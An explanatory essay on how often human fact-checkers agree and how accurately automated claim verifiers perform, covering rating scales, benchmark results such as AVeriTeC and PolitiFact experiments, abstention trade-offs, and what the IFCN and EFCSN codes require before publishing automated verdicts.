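In 2022, a claim spread that members of the US Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. The fact-checking site Snopes rated it False, and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two sites agreed on the facts. Salaries had not changed since 2009, but the 2022 spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets, and PolitiFact gave the claim some credit for that.

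If a researcher reduces the scale to true and false, both ratings become "false". The verdict is still right, but it no longer gives any sign that the rumour came from a real vote to spend more on Congress. A reader who had heard about the budget increase might reasonably think the fact-checkers had missed it.

Half True is harder to classify because it has to count as either true or false, and researchers disagree on which. A draft of Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) counted it as true. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, grouped it with the false ratings, reasoning that such statements contain an element of deception. The Florida ad about Rick Scott's education cuts would count as true in the first study and false in the second.

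Lim's draft also shows how two labels can create disagreement. Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker and reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite ratings", which led to headlines about fact-checkers who couldn't agree on what was true. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that now runs PolitiFact, reviewed the ratings and found no claim that one organisation had rated fully true and the other fully false. At least seven of the supposed opposites were neighbouring ratings on either side of the dividing line, such as Half True and Three Pinocchios. Poynter had an interest in the result, but its arithmetic was right. Reducing ratings to two labels made these small differences look like contradictions, even though it hides the difference between Snopes and PolitiFact on the pay rise.

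### The dispute over in-between ratings

The best-known attack on fact-checking as a whole is *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, by the political scientists Uscinski and Butler (2013). They objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one fact, and also rate predictions. They thought these habits assume that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate.

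Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn some of their examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She also pointed to the agreement among fact-checkers as a sign that they were accurate. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well. Lucas Graves, who watched fact-checkers at work for *Anatomy of a fact check*, argued that they often establish a fact by seeing whether the available evidence fits together, because there may be no simple way to compare the claim with reality.

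In the Duke Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, accepts that reducing a complex fact-check to Half True is subjective. He defends the practice as a service to people who won't read a thousand-word article, and points out that every rating comes with documented research. This is a good defence of PolitiFact, whose readers can easily open the article, but it is less useful to someone training a verifier on the ratings alone, since the dataset may keep the subjective rating and drop the explanation.

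The critics' two complaints also need different responses. Adding more labels doesn't make a claim about what caused a recession any less contestable. A statement that contains several facts is a more practical problem, with an obvious solution to try.

### Splitting a claim into parts

Guo and colleagues think that ratings like "half true" often average the parts of a composite claim. If a politician boasts that unemployment and productivity have both improved, and only one has, "half true" describes neither part. They suggest splitting such claims when building a dataset, or training software to split them.

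Giving each part of a claim its own verdict works well for a list, because the reader finds out which part is wrong. It would also help with a September 2026 campaign ad in PolitiFact's *Artificial intelligence* collection. The ad accused Senator Jon Husted of leading the push to bring data centres to Ohio and giving billions in tax money "to make it happen". PolitiFact rated it Mostly True, but readers can't tell from the label whether the qualification concerns his role, the amount or the purpose.

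Splitting a claim goes wrong when the claim is about how its parts are connected, as it was in the Rick Scott ad. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations that the people who had warned of climate change, the "Russia hoax" and the "Ukraine hoax" were the same people "now saying that AI is going to kill us all". A program that checked each part separately would find plenty of evidence that people have said these things, but the dispute was over whether the same people had said all of them. PolitiFact rated the statement False.

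A better program can keep "they are the same people" as a separate claim, which handles connections the speaker states. It doesn't help when the speaker only implies the connection, as in the remark about airline deaths. Software that supplies the implied claim, as TRACER tries to do, adds a claim rather than splitting an existing one.

Someone may also want a verdict on the whole statement afterwards. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) split the news answers of four AI models into separate claims and had an automated judge check them. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 contained 17 claims on average. The judge marked about 4% of the claims false, but 41% of the answers had at least one false claim. Whether those answers count as mostly true, or two in five count as failures, depends on how the claim verdicts are combined. *NewsBench* failed any answer with a false claim, which is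 a defensible but strict rule.

*NewsBench* also provides a test of whether splitting gets rid of grey areas. The researchers kept only claims that made a single, specific assertion, and asked experts with fact-checking experience to mark each one true or false. The instructions even included a tie-break, which was to choose "true" whenever the matter was ambiguous. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

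alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a test set of about 300 claims, a fifth of them unsupported, the experts reached 0.39. If each expert marked about a fifth of the claims false, two experts would agree by chance on 68% of claims (0.2² + 0.8²). An alpha of 0.39 would then mean that they actually agreed on about 80%, which is not much higher.

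Most of the disagreement was over how strictly to read the claim. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. This can't be split into smaller claims, but experts can still differ over how many states have to say so, and how openly.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Published fact-checks are hard to compare because organisations mostly check different claims. Lim found that PolitiFact and the *Post* had both checked only about one statement in ten. Altuncu and colleagues give the figures from her final article and from Lelo's study of Brazil's 2022 election. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided the problem by hiring three professional fact-checkers to research the same 207 news articles.

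| Comparison | Shared items | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and the *Post*, 2013–2016 (Lim) | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Snopes and PolitiFact, 2016–2022 (Lee and colleagues) | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Five Brazilian organisations, 2022 (Lelo) | 142 | 97 (68%) |
| Three hired professionals (Allen and colleagues) | 207 | 102 (49%) |

The last figure is lower partly because all three people had to agree. When they weren't unanimous, at most one of the three pairs could match, so pairs agreed on at most about 66% of articles on average. That is close to the other results, although the studies used different scales in different countries.

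The disagreements cluster in the middle of the scale. Lim found that the two organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on ratings like Half True and Mostly False. Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in statements Trump made as president. Claims that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire almost always got four Pinocchios, the *Post*'s harshest rating, while its Half True claims received a seemingly random number. For example, PolitiFact rated Trump's claim to have won environmental awards Half True because he had once received an award for donating land, but the *Post* gave it four Pinocchios.

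Across 109 statements, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.45. It might have been higher if the *Post*'s database had included milder ratings, since a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. Markowitz and colleagues' other main finding is nearly complete agreement on whether a statement was false. This is less impressive because the database contained only false or misleading statements, which left few opportunities to observe disagreement. They did look for 64 claims that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True and found just one in the *Post*'s list. That is reassuring, though a claim could also be missing because the *Post* never examined it.

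The most optimistic reading of the disagreements comes from Lee and colleagues, who examined the 228 claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had rated differently and found only one true conflict. It concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported. Snopes took him to mean immigrants, PolitiFact thought he could mean any American, and they gave the claim opposing ratings.

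Of the other 227 cases, 98 arose because the rating scales differ, since Snopes has labels such as Miscaptioned and Scam that PolitiFact lacks. In another 57, the matching software had wrongly paired different claims. Removing those mismatched pairs raises the agreement rate to 75%. Another 13 came from timing. For example, Snopes rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a COVID vaccine Unproven, and PolitiFact rated it False three days later.

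In the remaining 59 cases, including the pay rise, the organisations emphasised different things. Lee and colleagues treat these differences as minor, and for a reader they usually are, but they are real differences of judgement. They also occur within organisations. PolitiFact's Washington staff once leaned towards rating a Trump claim about his poll numbers Mostly False. An editor in Florida argued that the number was wrong but not wildly so, and pointed to PolitiFact's past rulings. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True.

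### What this means for testing a verifier

A verifier that reproduced every PolitiFact rating exactly would score about 70% on the 749 shared claims if Snopes's ratings were the answer key. A verifier that scored 70% against PolitiFact could be about as good as Snopes, or it could be calling outright hoaxes true, so it matters which claims it got wrong. Professional fact-checkers rarely disagree about a fabricated story, so a verifier that disagrees with them there has very probably made a mistake. A different rating on a Half True claim may only reflect the kind of disagreement that fact-checkers have with each other.

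One way to handle disagreement between fact-checkers is to have more people check each item. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* had six professional fact-checkers assess each article and took the most common answer as correct. Giving everyone the same evidence may also help. In *Ev2R* (2024), people who judged AVeriTeC claims using evidence they were given agreed on the verdict with an alpha of 0.73. This is only loosely comparable with *NewsBench*, because most of them build verifiers and they judged different claims, but it suggests that checkers disagree partly because they find different evidence.

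Wilde and colleagues had senior experts settle the disagreements, then had a senior fact-checker review more than 200 claims that the software had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the software was right or its verdict reflected a real ambiguity, such as a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. That figure is generous to the software because it counts ambiguous cases along with correct verdicts, but a simple comparison with the experts' labels would have counted all of these cases as errors.

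The hardest point to answer in Uscinski's reply to Amazeen is that professional fact-checkers can be unanimous and still be wrong. If a second Brazilian organisation had relied on the incomplete ministry database that misled Aos Fatos, the two would have agreed, and a verifier that found the missing record would have been marked wrong.

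## How often automated verdicts are right

Researchers usually test a verifier on claims that people have already checked and count how often it gives the same verdict. Fact-checkers often disagree, so a score well below 100% can be respectable. The score also depends on which claims are in the test, how many verdicts the verifier can choose from and what it can read. Some of the highest scores come from tests in which the verifier could read the fact-checkers' conclusion.

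### How a current verifier works

Language models now perform most of the tasks that researchers once divided among specialised programs. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a typical design. A language model reads the claim and plans web searches. The program runs the searches and fetches the pages, and the model summarises each page. The model then combines the evidence, searches again if something is missing, and chooses a verdict.

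ClaimCheck runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and agrees with the human verdict on 76.4% of AVeriTeC claims. Earlier systems scored lower with much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. But a program that always answered "refuted" would be right about 60% of the time, because that is the share of AVeriTeC claims that are refuted. ClaimCheck also searches the live web, and because the claims are several years old, it may find pages that didn't exist when the fact-checkers did their work.

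Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, present RealTiCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each retrieved article supports a claim. The program calls the claim supported if the share of supporting articles reaches a threshold. Suppose a search about a minister's resignation returns eight articles. Three confirm the resignation, and five discuss the minister without mentioning it. The share is 37.5%, so the claim passes a threshold of 25% but fails a majority vote. The researchers were surprised to find that majority voting often did worse than a threshold chosen for the purpose. One likely reason is that an article can fail to mention a claim without contradicting it.

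### Claims less than a day old

On benchmark datasets, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. This makes it harder to score well by always giving the most common answer. On the 2,000 PolitiFact claims that Tang and colleagues used, answering "false" every time would give an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.29.

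Restricting RealTiCheck's evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, restricting it to relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. Irrelevant pages therefore seem to have lowered the score more than unreliable ones did.

Most benchmarks use old claims, for which other people have already had time to publish evidence. Arya and colleagues therefore also hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with RealTiCheck's. With the threshold at 75%, the precision of its "supported" verdicts was 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of them. A threshold this high misses more claims that are actually supported. Lowering it to 25% balanced precision and recall better, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims.

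On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the F1 for supported claims was 0.87. That isn't much higher than 0.83, so disagreement among the fact-checkers probably explains only some of RealTiCheck's errors. With 174 claims, though, a few different decisions would noticeably change any of these figures.

This is one of the most realistic tests of a verifier, but these figures are for the less risky verdict, that the evidence supports the claim. Fact-checkers mostly publish when they think something is wrong. RealTiCheck's other verdict is that the evidence does not support the claim. For a claim that is a few hours old, this could mean that the claim is false or that nobody has reported on it yet. A publisher that reported "not supported" as "false" would be claiming more than the software had established.

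### PolitiFact's six ratings

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. They asked the models to give each claim's exact rating on PolitiFact's six-point scale or answer "not enough information". In the basic version, a model saw only the claim and the name of whoever made it. Some models could also search the web. In another version, software gave each model the six summaries most similar to the claim from a database of PolitiFact articles.

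The scores below are macro-F1. Random guessing would get about 0.16.

| Model | Claim only | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
| o3-mini | 0.27 | – | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.25 | – | 0.87 |
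| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | – | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |

Models that reason at length before answering did only slightly better than the others. Web search helped the OpenAI models a great deal and slightly hurt the Google ones, which almost never cited a page. The search version of GPT-4o gave PolitiFact's exact rating 77% of the time, but 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Comparing its score with the 70% agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact therefore makes the model look better than it is.

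The last column is an even weaker test of verification. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the six about 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying the rating. The experiment therefore can't show that the main limitation is access to the right information rather than how models reason about it, as DeVerna and colleagues conclude, though they may be right.

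Even then, the models made mistakes, though many were minor. GPT-4o with both search and summaries had the best result in the study, a macro-F1 of 0.92. It missed 36% of the Pants on Fire claims, but judging by its results for the other ratings, it must have rated nearly all of those False, which would hardly mislead a reader.

The study is good evidence that software can recognise a claim someone has already checked, but weaker evidence about new claims. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores in the first column are well out of date.

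### Results from the shared tasks

AVeriTeC's organisers also run a competition, or shared task, with stricter scoring. A verdict counts only if it matches the annotators' verdict and the program has retrieved enough of the evidence they used. This rule excludes lucky guesses, but it may also exclude correct verdicts based on different evidence.

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, by Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), reports a winning score of 63% in 2024. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, by Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), reports 33% a year later. The score fell because the organisers had banned commercial models, limited each program to one graphics card and an average of a minute per claim, and changed how they scored the evidence. The competitors used open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

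Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, list the 2025 results under both scoring methods. Their system won with 33% under the new method and would have scored 41% under the old one. A rival system, EFC, scored 20% under the new method but would have led their list with 49% under the old one. The choice of evidence measure can affect scores more than the difference between systems does.

The 2026 competition used claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, HUMANE, scored 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system using the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.7%, and one using GPT-5.1 scored 34.7%. The organisers' baseline, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 11.4%.

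These figures probably understate how often the verdicts were right. When people rated the retrieved evidence, their ratings correlated only weakly with the automatic scores, and hardly at all for HUMANE. HUMANE often lost points in the automatic scoring for leaving out an image that the raters considered unnecessary.

### Missing evidence and poor judgement

A verifier can fail to find the right evidence, or find it and draw the wrong conclusion. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures by checking the same 293 FEVER and AVeriTeC claims twice with a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The first time, the program searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had selected, so it could hardly miss what it needed. The second time, it searched all of Wikipedia for the FEVER claims and large archives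 of web pages for the AVeriTeC claims.

| Claims | Selected evidence | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 (written to be difficult) | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% |

On AVeriTeC, the search was clearly part of the problem. The annotators had cited pages for 99 claims, and the search found all of a claim's cited pages in only six cases, partly because the archives lacked many of them. The Wikipedia results fell because the program recognised only 14 of the 65 claims that lacked enough evidence, down from 49, though it did about as well as before on claims with a definite answer. Once it could find pages on the same subject, it gave a definite verdict on 48 of the 65. A few of those verdicts may have been right, since the annotators hadn't necessarily seen every relevant page.

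Even with the selected evidence, the program made 62 errors on claims that the evidence addressed, and in 56 of them the model had all the evidence. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence saying that the holiday honours them and correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but gave the verdict "supported". A safety rule detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

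In other cases, the model didn't divide two numbers to check a percentage. It was also given evidence that a story came from a satirical website, but answered that there was no information about the event itself. Running the program again on identical inputs changed 20 of the 293 verdicts, which would make it awkward for a publisher to defend one of them.

Larger open models make some of these mistakes too. Pavlíček and colleagues also gave identical evidence to ten open models with up to 122 billion parameters. Depending on the model, they failed to give a verdict on 8% to 38% of claims with a definite answer.

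When the evidence comes with the claim, the best systems now make few mistakes on clear-cut questions. In *SciTrue* (2026), an entry in a competition on scientific claims scored 96.2% on pairs of claims after its developers added GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The developers also found that the order of the released claims revealed the labels, and corrected for it. They reviewed the remaining errors and attributed most of them to the benchmark itself.

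Finding evidence has become easier in some respects. HUMANE's developers noticed that some pages in the 2026 competition's archive were empty because of login walls, and others contained only menus and cookie notices. They recovered 24% more text about the claims' wording by using a better program to read the pages. Poor sources also seem to have become less of a problem. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of the rated sources cited by OpenAI's search models counted as generally credible, although they leaned left politically.

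Outdated pages are harder to filter out because they often come from good sources. Vladika and Matthes (2023) point out in *Scientific Fact-Checking* that new research can make earlier evidence obsolete and that studies can reach different conclusions. A page that a reliable health agency published last year may now be wrong. A better model also won't help if nobody has published anything about a claim yet. A journalist can phone the hospital or the ministry, but a program that only reads the web has to wait until something is published.

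There is much less evidence of progress on partial truths, mainly because the tests contain so few of them. In the 2026 competition, only about seven of the 352 test claims had the label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. HUMANE scored on two of those seven, and the other systems scored on none. A developer could ignore this label and lose only about 2% of the available score, so the competition gives little incentive to get it right.

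The labels are sometimes debatable too. In an example from Akhtar and colleagues, the American congressman Morgan Griffith said in 2020 that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators found that emissions had fallen from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, and that carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. They labelled the claim as conflicting or cherry-picked. But emissions fell by 12% over the decade, and the rise in 2018 was far too small to reverse that. A verifier that answered "supported" would be marked wrong, even though many fact-checkers might agree with it.

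### When most claims are true

A verifier with high accuracy can still be wrong about a large share of the claims it calls false. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are false and 800 are true, and the verifier is right about 90% of each group. It correctly calls 180 of the false claims false, but it also calls 10% of the true claims, or 80, false. Of its 260 "false" verdicts, 80, or 31%, are wrong.

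Its "true" verdicts are much more reliable. Only 20 of the 740 are wrong, which is less than 3%. The verifier gets more true claims wrong than false ones because it checked four times as many of them, not because it is biased against them.

How often a "false" verdict is wrong depends heavily on the proportion of claims that are false. In AVeriTeC's 2025 test set, 72% of claims were refuted, because the organisers collected them from published fact-checks. If 720 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same verifier would correctly call 648 of them false and wrongly call 28 true ones false, so only 4% of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. Someone who tested it on a dataset like this could badly underestimate that percentage for a parliamentary debate, where the verifier would check every factual sentence and most statements are presumably true.

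Some models label true claims false more often than they label false claims true. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), which studied whether models trust some people's claims more than others', also tested seven commercial models on 800 claims without details of who had posted them. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of true and false claims that a model labels correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 0.79. GPT-5.4 mini got 0.62 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 0.63, and these two labelled 68–70% of the true claims false.

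By implication, the two smaller models caught roughly 94% of the false claims. In the invented example, such a verifier would catch about 188 of the 200 false claims but wrongly label about 550 of the 800 true ones false, so roughly three quarters of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. Even with Gemini's score of 0.79, a verifier equally accurate on true and false claims would be wrong in about half of its "false" verdicts. The models were answering short prompts, so a full verifier with good evidence should do much better.

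*NewsBench* reports that an automated judge was much more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false. Wilde and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to reject too much, but some of the gap may arise because only about a fifth of the claims in their test set were unsupported, which left many more supported claims to reject by mistake. After their senior fact-checker had reviewed the disputed cases, they estimated that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or at least defensible.

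### What abstention costs

A verifier can avoid some of these errors by withholding a verdict when its evidence is weak or its confidence is low. Suppose the verifier in the invented example abstains on 240 of the 1,000 claims, including most of those it would have gotten wrong.

| | Verdict on every claim | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that get a verdict | 1,000 | 760 |
| False claims called false | 180 | 156 |
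| True claims called false | 80 | 15 |
| Share of "false" verdicts that are wrong | 31% | 9% |

Abstaining prevents 65 wrong accusations but also loses 159 correct verdicts. Most of these are on true claims, but 24 are on false claims that now go unchallenged.

This works only because the verifier in the example is good at identifying the claims it might get wrong. If it picked the 240 claims at random, its coverage would fall by nearly a quarter and about 31% of its "false" verdicts would still be wrong.

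*GauntletScore* (2026) describes a system that breaks a claim into parts and puts closed questions about each part to several independent "readers". On a benchmark of 29,320 claims, two of these readers settled 5,911 by themselves and were right on 98.7% of them. Those claims made up only 20% of the benchmark and were probably among the easier ones, and the system needed a third reader for the rest. The benchmark also supplied the source text for each claim, so the readers didn't have to find any evidence.

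Other models have been worse at abstaining when they should. DeVerna and colleagues checked whether models answered "not enough information" when the database search had failed to find the matching PolitiFact article. The models usually gave a rating anyway, and when they did abstain, the search had often found the right article.

Developers can also write rules that force a verifier to abstain. Pavlíček and colleagues required the model to identify a passage that supported its verdict, and had it review any claim that seemed to report what someone had said. In the test with selected evidence, the rules replaced 24 verdicts with abstentions. Ten of those verdicts had been right. The abstention was correct in five cases, and in the other nine both the verdict and the abstention were wrong.

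The researchers count those nine as neutral because they don't affect the accuracy score. For a publisher they would be an improvement, since saying nothing is usually better than publishing an error. By that count, the rules stopped 14 wrong verdicts and ten right ones. The rule about reported speech was much less useful, because seven of the ten verdicts it blocked were correct. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states", about Nigeria, triggered the rule because the program had mistaken "states" for a verb.

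## What fact-checkers' codes require before and after publication

Nakov and colleagues thought fact-checkers could not safely publish automated verdicts partly because they have promised to follow standards such as the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). The IFCN, part of the Poynter Institute, introduced its Code of Principles in 2016. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has had a Code of Standards since 2022. Both networks use their codes to decide which organisations to accredit. Most of the rules would make unreviewed automated verdicts slower or more expensive to publish, but only one, in the European code, appears to forbid them.

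### How organisations join

The International Fact-Checking Network's (IFCN) *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out five principles: non-partisanship, open sources, open funding, open methods and honest corrections. An outside assessor who knows journalism in the applicant's region judges the applicant on 31 criteria and recommends approval or rejection, and the IFCN's advisory board then votes. The IFCN charges applicants $200, or less in cases of hardship, to pay the assessor. Signatories must reapply every year until they have passed five assessments, then every two years.

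Poynter's *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds* (2025) reports that the International Fact-Checking Network reviewed 226 applications in 2024 and certified 116. The other 110 were not necessarily all rejected, because a review took about six months on average and some probably ran into 2025.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Code of Standards* requires applicants to have published an average of four original fact-checks a month over the previous year. Two outside assessors, who don't know each other's identity, give their opinions on the application. The network also consults existing signatories from the applicant's country, and its Governance Body then decides by a two-thirds majority. Membership expires after 24 months, and members must repeat the whole procedure to renew it.

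In March 2026, the IFCN had 163 active signatories and another 22 under renewal, according to the Polish fact-checkers at the Demagog Association (2026). The Spanish organisation Maldita.es (2026) counted 62 EFCSN signatories that month. Some organisations, including Maldita.es, have signed both codes.

### What accreditation is worth

Losing accreditation could cost many European fact-checkers their main source of income. In a 2025 public comment, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network said its membership was one prerequisite for European organisations joining Meta's fact-checking programme. Although Meta has ended the programme in the United States, 56.2% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey took part in 2025. Meta supplied an average of 34.3% of revenue across all respondents, and 37.7% of those that reported their income from the programme got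 more than half their revenue from it.

IFCN staff review complaints against signatories and send those with merit to an assessor. Breaking the code can lead to removal from the list of signatories. After a serious complaint or controversy, the IFCN can also make an organisation reapply within 60 days.

The EFCSN has a longer list of sanctions. It can issue a private or public reprimand, suspend an organisation's voting rights or membership for up to three years, or expel it and refuse a new application for three to five years. Its Governance Body doesn't examine complaints about a single article unless the article seriously breaches the code. A fact-checker would therefore not normally lose its accreditation over one wrong verdict, even if the verdict damaged its reputation.

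### Rules that software could follow, at a price

These are the rules that matter most for automation:

| Subject | IFCN | EFCSN |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Set out relevant evidence for and against the claim | The same |
| Sources | Use the best primary sources, and more than one named source for each key element of the claim | Use the best primary sources, and at least two sources for the central claim |
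| Replication | Give enough detail for readers to repeat the work | Give access to everything readers need to repeat the work, when possible |
| The claimant | Ask for supporting evidence, where possible | Offer a right of reply, when appropriate and possible |
| Equal treatment | Apply the same standards whoever made the claim | The same |
| Editorial control | State publicly how it works and who exercises it | The same |
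| Editing | No rule on who edits | Someone other than the author must edit before publication |
| Corrections | Correct mistakes openly | Correct every known mistake promptly, and explain how substantial ones happened |

Current automated verifiers can easily list evidence for and against a claim. For a selective comparison like Giuliani's, they might find the unfavourable figures faster than a journalist. They could still miss important context that the claim omits, as could a human fact-checker.

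Both codes accept a single source when there is only one relevant source. Otherwise, a program has to check that its sources are independent as well as count them. Two news sites that repeat the same agency report are one source. The IFCN's rule is stricter for composite claims because it covers every key element. For the Florida ad about Rick Scott, a signatory would need sources on the education cuts, the tax breaks and the supposed link between them. A program that only reads the web cannot consult unpublished primary sources.

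Software is well suited to the replication rule in one respect, because it can save every search, page and calculation, which few journalists do. But running a language model again may produce a different verdict, as Pavlíček and colleagues found. The codes require only that readers can follow the evidence and check the finding themselves, not that a program gives the same verdict each time. A verifier could meet that standard with links, saved copies of pages and a written calculation, but not if the verdict came from the model's memory and the links were added afterwards.

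A program can email a minister's press office, read the answer and change its verdict, so the main difficulty with contacting claimants is that it takes time. The IFCN recognises that fact-checkers often can't contact the person behind an online claim, and that they needn't wait for someone who fails to reply "in a timely way". Neither code specifies how long that is, but a verdict that appears seconds after a speech gives the speaker no real chance to respond. Instant verdicts are therefore easier to justify for anonymous rumours than for politicians' statements.

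Equal treatment may be easier to demonstrate for software than for people. A publisher can run the same thousand claims through the software twice, switching the speakers' parties the second time, and count how many verdicts change. This is harder to do with journalists, who would recognise the claims the second time. The test wouldn't detect every bias, since the web may contain more criticism of one party, but newsrooms seldom have comparable evidence about their own staff.

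Both codes require organisations to disclose who exercises editorial control, but not to have that person read every verdict, so the requirement is a smaller obstacle to automation than it sounds. An editor could be publicly responsible for the choice of model, its permitted sources and the confidence threshold for publishing a verdict.

The rules on corrections take more work to follow as output grows. Suppose a verifier publishes 1,000 verdicts a day and 3% are wrong. If readers spot half of those errors, staff must make 15 corrections a day, besides answering complaints about verdicts that were right. The EFCSN's code requires them to explain how each substantial mistake happened. If they can't edit the original, they must send the correction through the same channel, so a wrong answer from a chatbot would need a follow-up message in the chat. The obligation covers only known mistakes,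 and an organisation will know about fewer of them if nobody reads its verdicts before publication.

### The rule that requires an editor

Article 2.J of the EFCSN's code requires each investigation to go through at least one round of editing "by someone other than the author before publication". This requirement is different because a publisher can't satisfy it by spending more on software. If a program wrote the fact-check, the ordinary reading is that a person has to edit it. The article doesn't define "someone", so a publisher might argue that a second program would do. But the organisations behind the code approved this wording in summer 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so they had little reason to specify that editors must be human.

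A publisher would have a better argument that a chatbot is not carrying out a new "investigation" when it repeats a published conclusion about the same claim. In Meta's programme, software similarly looks for copies of a claim that a fact-checker has already rated and labels them automatically. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network reports that this put labels on more than 27 million pieces of Facebook content in the second half of 2024. It defends the method because people reviewed the original ratings, so it evidently accepts that one edited fact-check can support a huge number of automatic labels. But a chatbot that combines several articles to judge a new claim is carrying out a new investigation, and article 2.J should apply.

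The article also leaves it unclear how many people must see a fact-check that software helped to write. Suppose a journalist asks an automated verifier about a claim, tidies up its draft and publishes it. If the software counts as the author, the journalist has met the requirement by editing the draft, but otherwise a colleague still has to edit it. The article doesn't specify how careful the editing must be either, so someone who spent ten seconds approving each verdict would arguably comply with the wording without serving its purpose.

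The IFCN's code has no equivalent requirement. Signatories must explain how they edit their fact-checks, which assumes some editing, but no criterion requires a second person. A signatory could in principle publish unreviewed verdicts if it disclosed the method and met the other rules, though an assessor might still object and the advisory board could reject the application. The IFCN's code, which Nakov and colleagues cited, is therefore a weaker barrier to full automation than their argument suggests. The European code, adopted a year after their survey, is a stronger barrier. Every team that Arnold interviewed for Full Fact already had an editor review its drafts, which is more than the IFCN's code requires.

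### The IFCN's review of its code

In June 2025, the IFCN announced a full review of its code for 2025 and 2026, including how generative AI, collaborative fact-checking and shrinking civic space were testing the existing standards. *Fact-checking leaders discuss opportunities and pitfalls of AI* (Nyariki, 2025) invited signatories to an online meeting on 9 October, where the IFCN would ask them which parts of the code needed updating and how to approach AI. Poynter's *2025-2026 Impact Report* (2026) confirmed that the review had begun and would cover AI standards, safety and commercial boundaries. Work was to continue in the lead-up to GlobalFact, the network's annual conference, in Vilnius in June 2026.

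The review had produced no published revision by the time of the conference. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, describes several discussions of AI but mentions no new code. In late June, the network's website for the code, *Commit to Transparency*, had no announcement of one either. The commitments published on the site in February 2026 do not mention AI.

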